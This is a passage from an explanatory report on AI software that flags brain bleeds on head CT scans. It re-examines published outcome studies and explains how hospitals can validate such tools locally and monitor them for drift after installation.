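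| Hip fracture | 7.26 days | 6.66 days | −0.60 days |
| All patients in the hospital | 5.29 days | 5.82 days | +0.53 days |

In the study by Davis and colleagues, stays shortened at least as much for patients without a bleed, who cannot benefit from a flag. Reports came only six minutes sooner, but emergency visits for these patients became 46 minutes shorter. Something other than the flags or faster reporting must therefore have shortened most of these stays, such as more staff, more free beds or a different mix of patients. The study also compared July to December with January to June, so seasonal differences could have contributed.

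The software could still have had some effect on emergency patients with a bleed. Their 36-minute reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.456), and the data are compatible with anything from an increase of about one hour to a reduction of about two. But the reduction was no larger than in patients without a bleed.

The results from Cedars-Sinai are more favourable. Stays for patients with a bleed shortened by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.032), and by more than in the two other groups whose stays also shortened. The average stay across the whole hospital became longer. However, the hospital was running other programmes to shorten stays at the time, including one in orthopaedics that probably affected the hip fracture group.

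Subtracting the 0.46-day reduction among scanned patients without a bleed leaves a difference of 0.84 days. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −0.4 to 2.1 days, so it could be due to chance.

The share of scanned inpatients diagnosed with a bleed also fell, from 13.2% before the software to 9.2% afterwards. The hospital may have scanned more low-risk patients or recorded diagnoses differently. Petry and colleagues did not compare how severe the bleeds were or measure how much sooner radiologists reported bleeds. A reduction of 1.3 days is hard to attribute to a pop-up that did not speed up reports in Basel or Alabama. Stays can also become shorter because patients die sooner, and Petry and colleagues did not record outcomes. Aidoc paid the publication fee.

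Neither study overlaps with the Covid-19 pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain the shorter stays.

### Deaths and disability at Sheba

Kotovich, Twig and colleagues (2023) studied emergency patients with a bleed at Sheba Medical Center near Tel Aviv. In *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, they compared patients from 2017, before the hospital installed Aidoc's tool, with patients from 2019. They report that mortality within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5% (p = 0.004), and that average disability at discharge fell from 3.17 to 2.84 on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

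The researchers' calculation exaggerates the fall in mortality. They left patients who died after day 30 out of the 30-day figures, although those patients were alive on day 30 and should count as survivors. They did the same at 120 days. Data collection ended on 1 May 2020, so patients from 2017 had much longer to die after these cutoffs, and the researchers excluded more of them. The table adds the excluded patients back, using the counts in the paper's analysis of blood-thinning drugs.

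| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with a bleed | 289 | 298 |
| Died within 30 days | 63 | 48 |
| Died later and left out | 61 | 23 |
| 30-day mortality, published | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| 30-day mortality, all patients | 21.8% | 16.1% |
| 120-day mortality, published | 31.8% | 21.7% |
| 120-day mortality, all patients | 26.6% | 21.1% |

The fall in 30-day mortality shrinks from ten percentage points to less than six and is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). At 120 days, p is about 0.12. These comparisons are unadjusted. Adjusting for differences between the patients made the published effect larger and might do the same here.

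Other changes could explain part of the remaining fall. The share of patients taking anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs (which stop platelets from clumping) fell from 41.8% to 28.8%. The share fell just as sharply among patients with heart attacks and strokes from blocked arteries, so either prescribing or record-keeping had changed. The number of patients with strokes from blocked arteries almost doubled, from 608 to 1,126, which suggests the hospital was admitting different patients or identifying them differently.

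Kotovich and colleagues used heart attack and stroke patients as controls. Mortality did not fall in either group, which is evidence against a general improvement in the hospital's care. But this comparison cannot rule out an improvement specific to bleeds, such as better intensive care for brain injuries or new reversal drugs. The "before" year may also have included some use of the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* (2021) reports that Sheba had been an early test site for Aidoc since 2016, although full integration came in 2018.

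The pandemic is an unlikely explanation, because every patient arrived before 2020. It could have affected only the last months of follow-up, and any extra deaths in those months would have made the 2019 results worse.

Kotovich and colleagues suggest that the tool helped by letting doctors reverse blood-thinning drugs sooner. In their study, 30-day mortality fell by about half among patients taking these drugs and by a fifth among the rest. But the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the researchers did not measure when patients received reversal drugs. Average CT turnaround fell only from 8.24 to 7.2 (the paper does not state the units), and this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

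Faster reversal would also have had to work implausibly well to explain the fall in mortality. Suppose that, because of the flags, every patient on blood-thinning drugs had received treatment within an hour, and that none would have otherwise. With the odds ratio from the US registry, mortality among these patients would fall from 36.5% to about 32%. Since they made up 42% of the 2017 group, overall mortality would fall by about two percentage points. This estimate is generous because it includes patients on antiplatelet drugs, which anticoagulant reversal does not counteract. Earlier blood pressure treatment or fewer missed bleeds could have saved more lives, but the study measured neither. Kotovich and colleagues describe their result as a correlation that does not prove cause.

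### Following individual patients in Uppsala

In *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, Bark, Basu and colleagues (2024) examined patients' records at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden for evidence of benefit. The hospital used HealthICH, an FDA-cleared tool from the Israeli company Zebra Medical Vision, to mark suspected bleeds in the worklist. Between December 2019 and April 2020, the tool analysed the scans of 2,306 patients and flagged 288. The study excluded stroke alarms.

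Reports on flagged scans were not significantly faster in any urgency category, by day or by night. For acute scans outside office hours, the median reporting time was 27.5 minutes with a flag and 28.4 minutes without one.

A neurosurgery resident reviewed 139 flagged patients whose reports had come faster than the median for unflagged scans of the same urgency, which Bark and colleagues call a time benefit. About half of the flagged patients met this definition, as one would expect if the flags had no effect. Doctors already knew the diagnosis in 67 of the 139 cases. Seventeen patients moved to a higher level of care, and eight had emergency surgery.

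Only 17 of the 139 reports came at least 30 minutes faster than the median, all for routine scans. None of those patients needed a neurosurgeon, a higher level of care or emergency surgery. Ten were having a follow-up scan for a known condition, and the tool had wrongly flagged three of the others. The two new bleeds were small subdural haematomas.

The urgent patients had little to gain from a flag because the neurosurgeon on duty looked at their scans immediately, often before the radiologist. Bark and colleagues think a flag could matter more in a smaller hospital without such specialists. Their study is also too small to rule out a rare benefit, such as a changed outcome for one patient in a thousand. The pandemic overlapped with the study's last months, but this matters less than in a before-and-after study because the flagged and unflagged patients came from the same period.

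### Missing trials and costs

A search found no randomised or stepped-wedge trial of a triage tool for brain bleeds that measured patient outcomes. In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals switch on the software one after another in random order, which helps separate its effect from other changes over time.

A randomised trial has tested software that detects blocked arteries. Radiology Business' *AI-powered stroke triage software meaningfully reduces treatment times, randomized trial finds* reports that the trial included 243 patients at four stroke centres. According to *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, clot removal started 11.2 minutes earlier with the software. The odds ratio for living independently after 90 days was 1.3, but the confidence interval of 0.42 to 4.0 is compatible with both considerable harm and a large benefit.

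A trial would need about 25,000 patients with a brain bleed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 19%. If 5% of scans show a bleed, that means about half a million scans per group, and a stepped-wedge design would usually need more. A trial could measure the time to anticoagulant reversal with far fewer patients. None of the four outcome studies measured this, although Bark and colleagues examined the time to surgery in seven patients and found no link with faster reporting.

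The four studies did not measure costs either. Petry and colleagues argue that shorter stays generally save hospitals money, and Aidoc cites their study and the one by Davis and colleagues as evidence that AI shortens stays. But the software does not save a hospital money if stays would have become shorter anyway. Bark and colleagues point out that the hospital must also pay for the software and its installation.

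## Checking a tool before and after installation

A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy on its own patients by running it on stored scans before radiologists see its flags. One test is not enough, because the software, scanners and patients can all change. The American College of Radiology (2026), the main professional body for US radiologists, has approved guidance advising imaging departments to test each tool locally before installing it and to monitor it afterwards. The college does not intend the guidance as a legal standard.

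### Testing on the hospital's own scans

The fairest test uses every eligible head CT from a fixed period, so nobody can choose which scans to include. A random sample, like the one Pettet and colleagues drew from a British teleradiology company's urgent head CTs, also works.

The list of scans should come from the image archive, because the tool's own results may leave out scans that it never received or could not process. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* describes how Aidoc's platform first identifies the body part and scan protocol, then rejects images with problems such as too much movement or metal. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* encourages manufacturers to give the reason for each rejection. With that information, a hospital can correct a protocol name that the software does not recognise,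 although it can do little about patient movement.

Radiologists' reports are the reference standard that takes the least work, provided the radiologists wrote them without seeing the tool's flags. An expert then re-reads the scans on which the tool and the report disagree. Suppose a hospital tests the tool on 2,800 scans, of which 140 show a bleed, and the tool has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 94%. If the reports are accurate, the tool will disagree with them on about 180 scans, which would take 30 hours to re-read at 10 minutes each.

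Any bleeds that both the tool and the report missed are among the remaining scans, about 2,500, that both called clear. If the expert re-reads 300 of these at random and finds no bleed, as many as 23 could still be hidden in the rest (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Counting those 23 would lower the tool's sensitivity from 85% to 73%. If the expert re-reads 1,000 and finds none, the limit falls to 5 hidden bleeds and the sensitivity is at least 82%.

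The American College of Radiology also advises departments to agree on an acceptable level of accuracy before testing a tool. Its website has a calculator that predicts how a commercial tool will perform at a member's own disease prevalence. A hospital can use it to see whether to expect many false flags, but prevalence alone does not show how well the tool will work with local scanners or detect small bleeds.

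### How many scans a test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of bleeds in the test, however many clear scans surround them. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times \text{Se} \times (1 - \text{Se})}{d^2}$$

bleeds. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 138, or roughly 140. If 5% of scans show a bleed, the hospital has to test 2,800 scans.

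| Bleeds in the test | Margin around a sensitivity of 90% | Scans needed at 5% prevalence | Scans needed at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 points | 500 | 250 |
| 50 | ±8 points | 1,000 | 500 |
| 140 | ±5 points | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| 385 | ±3 points | 7,700 | 3,850 |

Specificity is much easier to measure. The 2,660 clear scans in the third row would give it to within about one point.

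A pilot on 500 scans is too small to reliably distinguish a tool that finds 85% of bleeds from one that finds 92%. If 25 of those scans showed bleeds, the better tool would find 23 on average and the worse one 21 or 22. The worse tool would have a one-in-four chance of finding at least 23, and the better one would have about a one-in-seven chance of finding 21 or fewer. With 140 bleeds, a hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting that a tool labelled as finding 92% of bleeds actually finds 85%.

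Even 140 bleeds are too few to measure each type separately. In Geneva, about a fifth of the patients with a bleed had only subarachnoid blood. A hospital with a prevalence of 5% would need about 13,000 scans to measure sensitivity for that group with the same precision. Järlevi and colleagues had only 176 bleeds of all types from five months of scans in Stockholm.

### What can change after installation

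A tool's accuracy can decline even if its software stays the same, a problem radiologists call drift. The Radiology Business article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* lists new scanners, altered imaging protocols and changes in the patient population as causes.

Counting flags is an easy way to look for drift, but it mainly detects a rise in false positives. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 head CTs a month, 5% of them with a bleed, and its tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94%. The tool flags about 102 scans a month. If a new protocol lowers specificity to 90%, the monthly count rises to 140, and someone will probably notice. If sensitivity falls to 80% instead, the count drops only to 97, well within the normal monthly variation of about 19 flags either way.

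To detect that loss of sensitivity, the hospital has to compare the tool's flags with diagnoses. It would need about 85 bleeds, or nearly two months of scans, for an 80% chance of finding it.

### Two versions in Würzburg

A software update can suddenly change a tool's accuracy. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* tested two versions of a Siemens Healthineers bleed detector at the University Hospital of Würzburg in Germany. Both versions were prototypes, so the results illustrate what an update can do but don't describe a product on sale.

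The later version analysed 2,960 scans taken between 2020 and 2022. It found 294 of 314 bleeds (93.6% sensitivity) and raised 101 false flags (96.2% specificity). The earlier version had also analysed only 996 of these scans. On those 996, sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 88.3% with the later version, but false flags doubled and positive predictive value fell from 78.4% to 67.4%.

On the scans that both versions analysed, the later version's detection rate was 11 percentage points higher than the earlier one's. Comparing the earlier version's 77.7% with the later version's overall 93.6% gives a gain of 16 points, because the later figure includes 1,964 scans that only the later version analysed. On those scans it found 203 of 211 bleeds (96.2%), eight points more than on the shared scans. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The software and the scanner model were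 the same, so the bleeds or the reference diagnoses must have differed between the two groups.

Hospitals should compare versions of a tool on the same scans. A hospital that keeps the scans and confirmed diagnoses from its first test can run each new version on those scans, but this will not detect problems that arise with a scanner bought later.

The investigators explain that the developers had deliberately prioritised sensitivity and NPV over specificity. The developers had also added training scans and labels marking where the blood was. The published figures cannot show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from a greater tendency to flag scans.

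The later version also gave a confidence score from 50% to 100%. Treating every result below 60% as suspicious would have caught four or five more bleeds (the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent) and added 73 scans for review. The investigators chose that cutoff using the same scans, so it may work less well on new ones. They advise other hospitals to re-evaluate it.

In the United States, a company can include some changes like these in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe each change, how the company will develop and validate it, and its likely impact. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's recommendations are not binding (Congressional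 Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

An authorised change can still make a tool worse for a particular hospital. The American College of Radiology wants manufacturers to tell customers before a new version is installed and to point out any change in accuracy for particular patient groups. It advises hospitals to record which version they are running and to retrain users after each update.

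### Monitoring through radiologists' reports

Few hospitals can spare experts to re-read scans every month, so some researchers use language models to extract the diagnosis from each scan's report. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) monitored Viz.ai's bleed tool this way in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. They collected 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals between July 2024 and April 2025, and used eight open-source models and GPT-4o to determine whether the conclusion of each report described an acute bleed.

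Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, including all those on which the tool disagreed with the open-source models' consensus. In 236 cases (14%), they could not tell from the report's conclusion whether there was a bleed, for example because it recorded only that nothing had changed. In the remaining reports, the best open-source model recognised 85% of the reported bleeds and 72% of the clear scans. It would probably do better on ordinary reports, since the radiologists mainly checked those on which the tool and the consensus disagreed. A common error was counting swelling or blood in the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

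The choice of language model used to read the reports also affected how accurate the triage tool appeared. Flanders and colleagues measured agreement between the tool's flags and the reports with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.52 with GPT-4o alone and 0.57 with a vote among all nine models. The flags were identical in both cases, so a hospital that changes its language model could mistake the resulting change in the coefficient for drift in the triage tool.

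The study did not count the scans the tool failed to process, and the radiologists had seen the tool's results before writing their reports. The second problem is hard to avoid once a tool is in use. A hospital could hide the flags on a small random share of scans, as Wismüller and Stockmaster did in their trial, but those patients would lose any benefit from triage.

Checking only flagged scans can give a tool's PPV but not its sensitivity, because it leaves out the bleeds that the tool missed. Flanders and colleagues describe one such check, in a project covering 332,809 head CTs from 37 radiology practices, where reviewers examined the images and reports for 200 flagged scans.

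### The Stanford ensemble monitor

A monitoring method developed at Stanford University checks each result without waiting for a radiology report. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five neural networks of different designs to detect bleeds, using 18,370 scans from the Radiological Society of North America's competition dataset. The hospital's tool and the five networks analyse each new scan separately, and the method counts how many networks agree with the tool. It needs only the tool's yes-or-no output, so it works with commercial products whose internal calculations are secret.

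The radiologist should trust the tool more if all five networks agree with its result. Trust should fall if two or fewer agree on a flagged scan, or if none agree on an unflagged scan. Otherwise, it should stay the same.

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed, with an FDA-cleared tool that they do not name.

| Tool's output | All five agree, tool right | At least one disagrees, tool right | At least one disagrees, tool wrong | All five agree, tool wrong |
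|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
| No flag | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |
| Total | 1,479 | 848 | 454 | 138 |

The paper does not specify whether the row labels "ICH positive" and "negative" refer to the diagnosis or the tool's output. They must refer to the tool's output, because the counts labelled positive add up to only 843, while there were 1,315 bleeds, the sum of the 783 correct flags and 532 false negatives.

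The monitor fully agreed with a wrong output in 138 cases, which were therefore 117 missed bleeds and 21 false flags. The counts imply that the cleared tool had a sensitivity of only 59.5% and a specificity of 96.3%. According to Fang and colleagues, most of the 138 scans showed either an extremely subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one.

Disagreement by one network is not enough to trigger a warning, so the monitor warned about far fewer than all 454 of the other errors. The next table uses the paper's accuracy gains and false-alarm rates to estimate the number of warnings per 1,000 scans at 5% prevalence.

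| | Tool's errors | Errors with a warning | Correct results with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | 36 false flags | 11 | 1 or 2 |
| Unflagged scans | 20 missed bleeds | 4 | 14 |

The monitor is more useful for flagged scans, where most of its warnings are right. It warns about only a fifth of the missed bleeds, and for about another fifth, all five networks wrongly agree with the tool's negative result. A missed bleed is still less likely when all five agree. At this prevalence, about 2.2% of all unflagged scans would contain a bleed, compared with 0.9% of those where all five networks agreed with the tool.

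Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings on unflagged scans are not worthwhile at low prevalence. They compare a relative gain in accuracy with a share of scans, which are different quantities. In absolute numbers, a radiologist would review 18 scans to find 4 bleeds that the tool had missed. That could be worthwhile if the radiologist would otherwise miss them too, but the researchers did not test radiologists reading with the monitor. They assumed that radiologists would correct every error they were warned about.

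Agreement was highest for large bleeds, so the monitor gives radiologists the most reassurance on the cases where they need it least. The monitor might also add less to a better tool, whose remaining errors would probably be harder for the five networks to detect. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor's performance differed by sex, age and racial group.

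The researchers suggest that hospitals could also track agreement over months to detect drift, but have not tested this use. A fall in agreement would show that something had changed, but not whether the tool or the monitor had become less accurate. If a new scanner caused both to make the same errors, agreement might not fall.

### Registries and duties after sale

The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI tools' outputs with diagnoses that language models extract from radiology reports. It covers intracranial haemorrhage and 11 other uses of imaging AI. A hospital can compare its results with those of other sites that use AI for the same purpose, and investigate disagreements locally. If accuracy falls at every site after an update, the new version is probably the cause, whereas a fall at one hospital suggests a local change. The pooled data could also include enough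 scans to study uncommon types of bleed. When Radiology Business described the registry, four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were preparing to join.

The college also recognises hospitals that follow its advice, through a programme called ARCH-AI. The American College of Radiology's *Site Attestation Information* requires these hospitals to have a documented process for local experts to assess each tool on local data before long-term use. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the college's council is expected to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues want the accreditation programme to include real-time monitoring, and they suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible.

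The FDA has moved more slowly on monitoring than on planned changes. Its January 2025 draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, advises manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. In April 2026, the agency still intended to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive, and an FDA agenda places it on the "B-list" of planned guidance. The agency has also asked the public how to measure AI devices in real use, including which data to collect and when to involve human reviewers, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The FDA cited the limitations of monitoring after sale when it refused to exempt triage tools from premarket review, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

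Hospitals can report harm through the FDA's medical device reporting system, and the college advises them to assess possible safety events for reporting. These reports are a poor measure of a triage tool's accuracy because when a tool misses a bleed, the scan waits in the queue, and staff may never connect the delay with the software. Calculating an error rate from the reports would also require knowing how many scans the tool analysed.

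The college also advises hospitals to decide in advance who may switch a tool off and under what conditions. For a hospital with 50 bleeds a month and a tool that normally finds 90% of them, one possible rule is to investigate any month with 11 or more misses. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in a hundred months. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the rule would trigger one in about two months out of five.
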